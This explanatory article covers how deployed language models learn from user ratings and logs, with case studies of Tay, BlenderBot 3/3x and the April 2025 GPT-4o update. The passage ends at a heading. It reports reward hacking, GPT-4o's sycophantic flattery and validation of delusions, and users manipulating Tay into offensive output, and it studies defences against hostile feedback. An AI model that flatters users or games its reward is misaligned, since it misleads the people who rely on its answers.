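# AI systems that learn from their users, and how poor or automated input degrades them

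## How a deployed model learns from its users

Chatbots, coding assistants and similar products run on language models, programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece. What a model writes depends on its weights, the many numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Many developers keep training their models after release, partly on material from users, such as the questions they ask, the answers they rate, and the code suggestions they keep or delete. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless they opt out.

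This kind of training can fix mistakes that nobody at the company foresaw, but it can also pass users' errors on to the next model. A fair amount of the input, including prompts, ratings and training text, comes from scripts and other models rather than people. Whether a system can become better than its input depends a lot on how it learns.

The word "learning" is a bit misleading here, because an ordinary language model's weights normally don't change while someone is using it (*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, 2026). *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes deployed agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, as largely static for the same reason. If someone corrects a chatbot, it will usually respect the correction for the rest of that conversation, since the correction is now part of the text the model reads. In a new conversation,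 the model doesn't have that text and its weights are the same, so it is about as likely to make the mistake as before.

### From a rejected answer to a new version

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many days February had in 1900, and the model answers 29. The user clicks thumbs-down and types "No, 1900 wasn't a leap year." The user is right, because in the Gregorian calendar a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

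The developer has to store an exchange before it can change what the chatbot tells other people. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) represents each stored exchange as a triple $(x, y, u)$, where $x$ is the task, $y$ is the model's answer and $u$ is the user's next message.

A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule, a test or another model, must then decide whether the triple becomes a training example and what it should teach. This is difficult because one message can combine a correction with other requests. The user might also have asked for an explanation using a kitchen analogy, and then for an unrelated poem. In the scheme of Li and colleagues, the correction should change the model's default behaviour because every valid answer must get that point right. The kitchen analogy is a preference that fits some occasions, and the poem teaches nothing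 about the original question. If the judge accepted the whole message for training, the model could start using kitchen analogies with everyone.

The developer then trains the model by adjusting a copy of its weights, using this example and many others, and saves the result as a checkpoint, a version of the weights that it can test and release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process in unusual detail. OpenAI starts from a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, trains it on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", and then runs reinforcement learning (explained below) with rewards from several sources.

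OpenAI says it then tests the candidate model with prepared question sets, hands-on checks by staff, safety tests, and finally an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model while the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The A/B test relies on the same kind of judgment that may already have shaped the training, so if users like a wrong answer, they will favor it in both. An outside check provides evidence about quality that the model in training cannot influence. For the February 1900 example, a calendar program would be enough.

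Tests also have to check whether the new version has lost any abilities. Training on new material can damage old abilities, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is one reason *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends that developers update weights less often than they use other kinds of adaptation, and that they accompany weight updates with regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works.

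If the checkpoint passes, it replaces the old model, users react to its answers, and the cycle starts again. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the first year after launch. The coding company Cursor has shortened the cycle to about five hours.

### Memory, and weights that change during use

Two other mechanisms are also called learning. The more familiar one is memory, in which the product saves notes about a user and later gives them to the model as text, without changing the model's weights. In the settings of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for example, a user can opt out of model training and still keep personalisation, so that Copilot remembers details from past chats but Microsoft does not train on them. If our user asks the chatbot to remember that 1900 was not a leap year, it will probably tell that user from now on that February 1900 had 28 days, but it will still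 tell everyone else 29.

Memory is more practical to correct than weights because someone can open the store, find the note and delete it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that once training has spread an experience across the weights, it becomes much harder to trace where a behaviour came from or to remove a single record. Researchers often use "continual learning" for both memory and weight updates, and the definition for agents in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers updates to stored state, to the weights, or to both.

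The other mechanism changes the model's weights while the system is running. In test-time training, part of the model updates on the text it is currently processing (in some experiments, on text it has just written), so that information from the text remains available after the text has left the model's context window. *Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that write new facts into a model this way. One of them, ROME, retained its edits at all 13 settings tested, but also disturbed unrelated behaviour at every setting. A fix for February 1900 could in principle disturb the model's answers about some other date.

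*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that falls between the slow cycle and test-time training. It stores conversations as they happen, scores them, trains a small add-on to the weights in the background and loads the result into the running model. In a test of 100 scenarios, an 8-billion-parameter model had to obey complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. Without updates, the model obeyed 27.2% of the time. Giving it past examples as text didn't help (24.1%), but the best of three methods for updating the weights reached 75.2%. The experiment was small and covered only one task, and a program checked the answers, whereas most conversations have no such check.

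### Prompts, judgments and text to imitate

User input enters training as prompts, judgments and text to imitate. A prompt is what someone asks the model to do, and the collection of prompts determines which situations the model practises on. A judgment is an assessment of how good a response was. Text to imitate is an example of what the model should have written. In the February case, the question is the prompt and the thumbs-down is the judgment. The user's correction is close to text to imitate, but a person or program still has to turn "1900 wasn't a leap year" into "February 1900 had 28 days."

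Faults in prompts, judgments and text for the model to imitate do different damage. Odd prompts mostly waste effort or tilt the model towards odd topics. A wrong judgment can push the model in the wrong direction, and the model copies mistakes in text that it imitates. A single reviewer may supply both judgments and text to imitate. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers assess whether answers from its Gemini assistant were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and also suggest better ones.

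Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a stated complaint. Implicit feedback is a judgment the developer infers from the user's behaviour, such as keeping a suggested edit or asking the same question again. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, a notice to staff and students about GitHub's coding assistant, lists both kinds among the data that GitHub may use for training: thumbs up and down, and the suggestions that programmers accepted or modified.

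Implicit feedback is attractive because people rarely rate anything. To see how much it might add, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers to 1,336 questions. A model that predicted the workers' preferences from the answer text alone was right 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. Adding the behavioural signals raised this to 64%, a real gain, though more than a third of the predictions were still wrong. Behaviour is also ambiguous, since a user might close the window because the answer was wrong or because it was time for lunch.

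Automated input, meaning input from a script, bot or model instead of a person, can take any of these forms. In the experiment by Fallah and colleagues, a model wrote the hostile prompts. *MARS* (2026), a system that chooses which of several models should answer each message, learns from another model's scores, although it could use user ratings, accepted edits or completed tasks instead. Some of OpenAI's ideal responses come from existing models. Automated input can still be good. For example, a ten-line script that applies the calendar rules will judge answers about February 1900 better than most people would.

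### What the companies' policies allow

The main AI companies all reserve some right to train on consumer conversations. Under its March 2026 policy, OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT, except in temporary chats, unless they opt out. It does not train on business customers' data by default. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced similar terms from 24 April for the free and individual paid versions of Copilot, with an opt-out and an exemption for business plans. Microsoft trains on conversations with its own consumer Copilot, but excludes users who have opted out, are under 18 or have not signed in, as well as users in several countries, including Brazil and South Korea. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), as clarified in March 2026, states that the company may train on messages that people choose to share with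 its AI features.

Anthropic tells consumers in *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, whose latest changes took effect in July 2026, that they control whether their conversations improve its models, and that it keeps the data for five years if they agree. Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that users had to switch training on before a 2025 revision, and have had to switch it off since then.

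Opting out of training does not always cover ratings. With the activity setting off, Google doesn't train on future Gemini chats unless the user submits feedback, in which case it uses the feedback and up to 24 hours of preceding chats. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists thumbs up and down as a ground for using a conversation, separate from general permission, safety flags and special programmes such as its trusted testers. The training data therefore probably overrepresents consumers relative to businesses, and people who often rate responses.

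### Three ways to train on the data

The plainest method is imitation. The developer picks a good response $y^*$ to a prompt $x$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that response more probable, which means lowering the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to $y^*$ after reading $x$. Imitation needs a response worth copying. A bare thumbs-down on "29" doesn't supply one.

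Reinforcement learning can use the thumbs-down. The model writes a response, something assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes the response more or less likely accordingly. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the routine as a loop of collecting experience, computing rewards and updating the policy, "policy" being the field's word for the model that acts. In its simplest form one update is

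$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make response $y$ more probable, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The reward is $r$, and $b$ is a baseline, typically the average reward for comparable responses. If a thumbs-up counts as 1, a thumbs-down as 0, and the average is 0.6, the rejected "29" gets a factor of −0.6 and becomes less likely, while an approved answer gets +0.4. Without the baseline, the rejected answer would produce no update.

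The formula assumes that the data is on-policy, meaning that the current version of the model wrote the response. User logs usually aren't on-policy, because an older version wrote the responses. Fallah and colleagues corrected for the difference by reweighting. Even with this correction, reusing a conversation with one of their algorithms improved results for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable beyond that.

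The reward signal, the number that training tries to raise, can come from a rating, from behaviour, from a test or from another model. People cannot rate every response a model writes during training, so developers often train a reward model to predict what people would say. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the standard recipe. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one, $y_w$, a higher score than the rejected one, $y_l$. The usual loss is

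$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If people preferred "28 days" to "29 days" and the reward model scores "28 days" two points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If the model scores it two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training adjusts the model to correct the order.

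A developer can use preference pairs to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it, or train the language model directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimisation (*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, 2025). The direct method scores a response by taking its log-probability under the model being trained, subtracting its log-probability under a frozen earlier copy, and multiplying by a constant.

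### A model that helps to write its own training data

Textbook machine learning assumes that the training data come from some fixed source that doesn't care which model the developer is training. User data break this assumption. The chance of finding a given triple in the logs is

$$p(x, y, u) = p_{\theta_t}(x)\;\pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)\;p(u \mid x, y).$$

The middle factor is the deployed model, with its current weights $\theta_t$. The prompts also depend on the model, because people learn what a chatbot is good for and ask accordingly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a more severe form of this dependence, in which a model's decisions shrink one group's share of the data every round until the group disappears from it. Users who leave because they get poor answers would be an example.

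Write $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ for the data that result from deploying weights $\theta_t$. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, expressed retraining as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\; \ell(Z; \theta).$$

In words, the next weights are those with the lowest average loss $\ell$ on data that the present weights helped to produce, which creates a feedback loop. Their example is a bank that predicts a borrower may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

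They also give a toy example that can be worked by hand. A model forecasts a yes-or-no outcome for two kinds of people, marked $X = 1$ and $X = -1$. Its forecast probability of yes is $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, but the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, each retraining sets $\theta$ to $0.2 + 0.2\,\theta$. Starting from $\theta = 0$, which forecasts 50% for everybody, $\theta$ becomes 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, where further retraining changes nothing.

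The model settles at $\theta = 0.25$, where the average squared error is 0.1875, but the error would be lower, about 0.1833, at $\theta = 1/3$. The stronger forecast is a less accurate description, but it pushes people's outcomes further from 50–50, which makes them easier to predict. A developer who looked only at the error would prefer the model that interferes more.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and the data change only slightly when the weights change. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Large neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining a chatbot will converge. It does suggest monitoring how strongly users and their data respond to each new version.

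Errors also carry over from one round of retraining to the next. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) split the error after each round into new error from that round's limited sample and inherited error from the imperfect model that generated the sample. Their experiments include a language-model system that helps to select its own training responses. They found that ignoring the inherited error can make confidence intervals much too narrow, even after many rounds.

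Users can rate only the answers a model shows them, so a successful fix ends the supply of new evidence against the old mistake. In the February example, once a version reliably answers 28, the logs stop recording rejections of 29, and the existing evidence becomes outdated.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Some feedback is wrong by accident, which is called random error. Suppose everyone knows the leap-year rule but hits the wrong button one time in ten. Of 1,000 ratings of the wrong answer "29", about 900 will still be negative. The mistakes weaken the signal without reversing it, and the average becomes more precise with more ratings.

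Reward models can tolerate a lot of random labels in their training data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by making a growing share of the labels random. On a benchmark where guessing scores 50%, the reward model was right 80.4% of the time with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters, and 53.2% with all of them. Accuracy fell more on reasoning questions and difficult chat questions than on safety questions.

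Suppose instead that 70% of users believe every fourth year is a leap year and don't know that most century years are exceptions. They approve of 29 and reject 28. This error is systematic, so more ratings only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer. Training also tends to amplify it. If "29" earns an average reward of 0.7 and "28" earns 0.3, an update that keeps favouring the higher reward will, unless something limits it, push the model towards saying 29 every time, even though only 70% of users believe it.

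Training through a reward model can worsen the effect of bad feedback. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), reward models tend to memorise faulty patterns in preference data, and the reinforcement learning that follows amplifies them. This can lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. For example, if raters prefer confident answers, the model can earn more reward by sounding sure of itself without becoming more accurate.

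Some systematic errors do little harm, though. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted all the labels uniformly, as if every rater were slightly too generous, accuracy barely changed. This fits the formulas above, since a constant added to every rating cancels out in $r - b$ and in the gap between two scores. The harmful errors are those that rank worse answers above better ones. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* shows formally that keeping responses in their true order is enough for training to improve the model.

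Preference data contain many errors. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites findings that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular set of human preferences, are noisy. A developer can't tell from this total how much of the noise is slips and how much is shared bias, and the two are very different problems even at the same rate.

Automated judgments are especially prone to errors that skew in the same direction. A thousand people make many different mistakes, some of which cancel out, whereas a single judge model biased toward long answers will apply that bias to every response it scores. People can produce the same effect if enough of them deliberately skew their feedback the same way.

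## Tay and BlenderBot 3, two chatbots taught by the public

Tay is the best-known case of people deliberately teaching a chatbot bad habits. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. There is little evidence for the common claim that Tay proves a system that learns from the public will learn the worst of it. Six years later, Meta ran a much better documented experiment with BlenderBot 3, which also attracted many hostile users. Meta still used their conversations to build a better version.

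### Did Tay learn from its users?

Tay imitated the way a young American woman might write online. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had trained it on anonymised public data, that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people, and that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Microsoft had some reason for optimism, since 15 million people in China were already talking to a similar chatbot, Xiaoice.

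Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages. According to Ingram (2016), it denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known female game developer. The main official account is Microsoft's blog post of 25 March, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). In it, the company apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". It wrote that it had expected Tay to improve through more interaction, and admitted a "critical oversight" in preparing for this attack. Microsoft never published the mechanism behind the failure, so outsiders don't know what the oversight was.

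The Verge looked through more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies, according to its report, which is preserved in the AI Incident Database. If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it did. This isn't evidence of learning, because a bot can repeat a sentence without changing what it tells anyone else. In a screenshot, however, the reply would look just like a learned belief.

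The same report found that some of Tay's odder remarks came unprompted. Tay may have learned these from users or from the public data that Microsoft used before launch. To find out which, someone would have to check whether phrases from one group of users later appeared in Tay's replies to people outside that group. Microsoft presumably had the logs to do this, but it hasn't published such an analysis.

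The company's other statements don't settle the question. Ingram quotes one from 24 March: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that a spokesperson told the publication users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", and that description also fits a bot that merely repeats things on request.

Tay came back briefly on 30 March and this time went wrong without trolls. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reports that the bot appeared to be stuck in a loop, talking to itself and a few other accounts. It posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers.

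It is well documented that Microsoft hoped Tay would learn from conversation, that users ganged up on it, and that it posted vile things. It is plausible, but only inferred, that the users' messages also changed how Tay talked to other people.

### BlenderBot 3 before any retraining

Meta's AI researchers put BlenderBot 3 on a public website on 5 August 2022. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters. The chatbot could search the internet and store notes about the person it was talking to.

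Within days of BlenderBot 3's release, Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that the bot repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. The public can't have retrained it. In a footnote to the title of their technical report, *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain that training happens in "successive large batches" and that "the model is not updated online". The offensive replies must have come from the original training, from web pages the bot found, or from the way a user steered the conversation. A chatbot can evidently cause a scandal in its first week without learning anything from its users, which is another reason for caution about attributing Tay's behavior to what its users taught it.

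Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, responded on 8 August in a note at the top of the launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. Users had given feedback on 260,000 of the bot's messages and flagged 0.11% as inappropriate. That rate is low, but it amounts to nearly 300 messages, and newspapers could report any of them.

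Meta had limited BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States who agreed not to provoke it into offensive statements on purpose. Users could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. A safety classifier (a model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe) and a list of keywords checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject.

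Users could give each of BlenderBot 3's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, such as off topic, nonsensical or rude. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it should have done better. Shuster and colleagues warned that people might use this feedback to teach the model falsehoods or abuse. They wrote that nobody should deploy a model trained on the new data before studying how the data affected its safety.

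Meta had tested the cycle beforehand with paid workers. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), the workers asked chatbots for help with tasks like finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas. They marked each reply as good or bad. For bad replies, they also said which step had failed and supplied a better search query, a relevant passage or a better answer. The researchers retrained the models on this feedback, then collected a second round from workers using the new models. Training on the second round improved the results again.

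More specific feedback helped more. For the older BlenderBot 2, workers rated 33.2% of replies as good before the extra training. This rose to 37.8% with the best method for learning from plain good-or-bad labels, 42.0% with corrections to the step that had failed, and 47.0% with both. These workers were paid to help, but the public had no obligation to, and most of its feedback was a thumbs up or thumbs down.

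### How good was the public's input?

By June 2023 Meta had a retrained model, BlenderBot 3x, which *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes. Users had contributed over 353,000 conversations, with 6.2 million messages and more than 155,000 items of feedback. The team based its experiments on the about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months.

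The team classed about 30% of participants as adversarial, meaning they tested the bot's limits or sent it toxic messages. The share depends on a rather arbitrary cutoff. A conversation counted as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. Under that rule, 26% of conversations were adversarial. A 1% cutoff would have made it 47%.

Publicity also affected how users behaved. The users Meta attracted with a small advertising campaign before the official launch were much less hostile than later ones. After the press coverage, people wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. Different settings seem to attract different kinds of trolls, and Meta's researchers cite Tay and Xiaoice as an example.

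Xu and colleagues had three paid raters judge the quality of each of about 13,000 messages and took the majority view. The raters called 83.1% of the bot's messages good, but only 66.3% of the humans'. Adversarial conversations account for part of the gap, since only 45.5% of human messages in them were rated good, against 77.2% of the bot's. But humans also scored lower in ordinary conversations, at 75.4% against the bot's 85.5%. The most common faults in human messages were ignoring what the bot had just written (10.7%) and being inappropriate (10.3%).

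It doesn't follow that people were worse at conversation than a 2022 chatbot.

The raters judged whether each message was a good reply, and someone testing a chatbot may see no reason to answer its questions about their hobbies. The human side of these conversations is still a poor example for a chatbot to imitate.

The flags were informative but unreliable. The raters called 82.5% of bot messages good when users had not reacted to them, but only 45.8% of those flagged as inappropriate. If Meta had treated every such flag as correct, it would have trained the model to avoid acceptable replies nearly half the time. The raters also approved of 53.2% of the messages flagged as nonsensical and 38.4% of those flagged as off topic. A thumbs-up was less informative than a thumbs-down, since the raters called 89.7% of messages with a thumbs-up good, compared with 82.5% of those with no reaction.

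Trolls don't explain most of this disagreement. The raters rejected "inappropriate" flags only slightly more often in adversarial conversations (50.0%) than in ordinary ones (44.0%), and they rejected "off topic" flags less often in adversarial conversations. Apparently many people who insult a chatbot still click its buttons honestly. Much of the disagreement may come from people's different ideas of what is rude or makes sense.

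The agreement rate also depends on how agreement is counted. In an earlier and smaller sample, Shuster and colleagues found a much higher rate, 79% of users' dislikes, but they counted a single dislike among the three raters as agreement.

### Filtering out the trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of how much damage hostile users could do by lying about their ratings. The test used simulated users, and the researchers knew which ones were trolls. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using 200 labelled examples, about ten per user. When all the users were honest, the classifier was wrong 4% of the time. When half were trolls who flipped 80% of their labels, the error rate rose to 31%.

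Trolls tend to be repeat offenders, and the most successful filter relies on this. It divides the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and compares the model's predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. After doing this for every part, it discards everything from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. From the remaining users, it discards only the examples where label and prediction disagree.

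This method reduced the error from 31% to 12%. Assessing each example in isolation gave an error of 19%. Discarding whole users without the second step gave 23%, partly because it threw away the trolls' correct labels. Even a perfect filter would have left an error of 8%, since removing bad data leaves less to learn from.

When there were no trolls, filtering raised the error from 4% to 5% because it discarded some honest labels. It also failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submit only subtly unsafe messages and always label them safe. Against these trolls, the error was 21% without a filter. No method lowered it, and the filter that had worked best against ordinary trolls raised it to 28%. One likely reason is that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages.

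A more basic problem is that this kind of filter measures agreement rather than truth, so it can protect against vandals only when most users are right. In the earlier example, where 70% of users wrongly approve of "29", it would treat the people who know the leap-year rule as the trolls.

Ju and colleagues did not study repeated rounds of training, so their results do not show whether the errors that slip through would build up or fade.

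### Paid raters and the reward model

Meta next needed a reward model that could label any message as good or bad. The team had 94,428 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users and 22,928 judgments from paid raters, and tested each source on messages where three paid raters agreed.

With user reactions alone, the reward model was right 80.7% of the time. Filtering out unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. The gain was much smaller than in the test with simulated trolls, which makes sense if most of the real trolls were clicking honestly. The paid judgments alone gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered reactions raised this to 89.2%.

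In a separate comparison, a reward model trained on 1,931 paid judgments was more accurate (82.5%) than one trained on about 80,000 user reactions (80.7%). Adding all the user reactions to some 19,000 paid judgments raised accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.9%.

Some of that advantage may come from the test, because paid raters also supplied the correct answers. A reward model that has learned the raters' tastes will score well even where users reasonably disagreed with them. This is a limitation for a product that is supposed to please its users.

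The public still made an important contribution by supplying the prompts. Paid raters gave the best judgments, but the messages they judged came from the public's conversations with BlenderBot. When the team trained a small model on existing dialogue datasets instead, it didn't improve at all. Xu and colleagues suspect that those datasets were too different from what BlenderBot's users talked about.

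### Training away from bad responses

For good responses, the team used ordinary imitation. For bad ones it used a method called the Cringe loss. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a score. For each token of a bad response, the method picks another token that the model also scores highly, and computes

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + e^{s^-}},$$

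where $s^-$ is the score of the token in the bad response and $s^+$ is the score of the alternative. This is the reward-model loss from the previous section, applied to single tokens instead of whole answers, so training pushes the bad token down relative to the alternative.

In the February example, training might make "29" less likely relative to "28", but it might equally pick "30" as the alternative. The Cringe loss moves the model away from a bad response without showing it a good one, so the team combined it with imitation.

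Users had reacted to fewer than 5% of the bot's messages, but the reward model could label all of them. After a round of training, the team had the improved model write new responses to the same conversations, scored them with the reward model, and trained on the results. By then most of the judgments were automated, although they came from a model trained on human labels.

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of using the data on a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. They scored the results with the reward model and by word overlap with answers that lab members had written.

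| Training data | Reward model's score | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 data | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Plus existing dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| Plus all human messages, to imitate | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| Plus all bot messages, to imitate | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Plus bot messages with users' own thumbs | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Plus bot messages labelled by a reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% | 16.78 |
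| Plus only the good bot messages, according to the main reward model | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Plus good and bad bot messages, according to the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Training the model to imitate users made it worse on both measures. Training it directly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gave mixed results, but using those ratings to train a reward model, which then labeled all the messages, improved both measures. The reward model covers far more messages than the users rated and can compensate for some careless ratings.

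The middle column overstates how well the last three methods did, because the reward model that scored them had also chosen their training examples. The overlap with the lab's answers is a more independent measure, and it rose much less. The last row is also somewhat uncertain, since the paper's text gives 90.4% and its table gives 94.5%.

### BlenderBot 3x

The team then ran three rounds on the full 175-billion-parameter model, discarding positive examples from any user who had written something unsafe in the conversation. During the second round, the researchers reviewed the errors and noticed that the reward model was missing some obvious faults, such as repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They added rules to catch these faults, which a fully automatic cycle might have kept rewarding, and began to accept a label only if the reward model gave it a probability above 80%.

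Paid raters judged the resulting models on 213 conversations that the team had kept out of the reward model's training. They rated 85.3% of the original BlenderBot 3's responses as good. This rose to 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third, so the share of bad responses fell by more than half. The share of nonsensical responses, however, rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in the first round before falling to 2.5% in the third.

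This is better evidence than the reward model's score, because people made the judgments. But they were the same kind of paid raters whose labels had trained the reward model, so the result mainly shows that BlenderBot 3x improved by their standards.

Ordinary users seemed to agree, but their evidence is weaker. In 957 conversations with the new model, they liked 3.47% of its messages and disliked 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for the old one. But they flagged the new model slightly more often as nonsensical or repetitive. With so few reactions, these differences may be due to chance.

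### Better conversation did not bring better safety

All 213 test conversations had safe contexts, so the 94.4% figure doesn't cover the situations in which a chatbot is most likely to embarrass its maker. Xu and colleagues tested those situations separately on the 3-billion-parameter model, using a safety classifier to judge the responses.

Training for general quality did not make the model safer in the most hostile conversations. The original model's responses were safe 64.2% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the model trained with the reward model. The team suggests that the reward covered too many things besides safety, and that some of the positive examples were unsafe.

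Training the model with the Cringe loss on unsafe responses barely improved safety (64.8%) and lowered the reward model's score for general quality from 90.4% to 71.3%. The model often became incoherent, perhaps because it had learned what not to write about sensitive subjects without learning what to write instead.

The researchers then gave the model a stock reply to use in each unsafe context, which called the subject sensitive and suggested talking about something else. Safety in the most hostile conversations rose to 99.4%, but the quality score fell to 39.7% because the model now used the stock reply in harmless conversations too. Varying the reply's wording and having it name the topic brought quality back to 87.7%. Finally, the team added examples of the stock reply in safe conversations and marked them as bad. The resulting model was safe 99.6% of the time in the most hostile conversations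 and scored 90.4% for quality, as high as before the safety training.

Those figures probably overstate safety somewhat. The classifier that judged the responses had also helped choose the unsafe training examples, so it would have missed the same kinds of unsafe message at both stages.

The team had retrained this classifier on BlenderBot's conversations, where its F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The old classifier was at a disadvantage there because it had let through every failure in the data. On an older set of deliberately difficult messages, the new classifier scored lower than the old one, 79 against 86.

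### What Meta did differently

Anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay. BlenderBot's terms of use slightly limited who could talk to it, but they didn't keep hostile people out. It probably mattered more that users couldn't directly control what BlenderBot learned. Their conversations affected the weights only through paid raters and the reward model, and the final version was trained to imitate the better bot messages instead of the users' own.

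Microsoft's apology contains too little detail about Tay's filtering to compare it properly with Meta's. Removing suspicious users improved Meta's reward model by about one percentage point, while the paid judgments improved it by about eight.

If Tay did learn as it went along, the timing also differed, because nobody could have tested its new behaviour before the public saw it. Meta spent ten months going from BlenderBot 3 to BlenderBot 3x, which gave the researchers time to find the faults in their reward model and to discover that better conversation had not made the small model safer. They never tried updating BlenderBot live, so their experiments don't show how badly that would have gone.

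## GPT-4o in April 2025 and training on thumbs-up ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Most of those ratings were presumably sincere rather than the work of trolls. The new version still flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

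### The update and the rollback

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two explanations. Complaints came quickly. A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that when one user jokingly proposed opening a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

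OpenAI wrote that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, because this was much quicker than replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

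The version OpenAI went back to was also somewhat sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a version from late March, known internally as GG, and was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it anyway because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

### How one reward can weaken another

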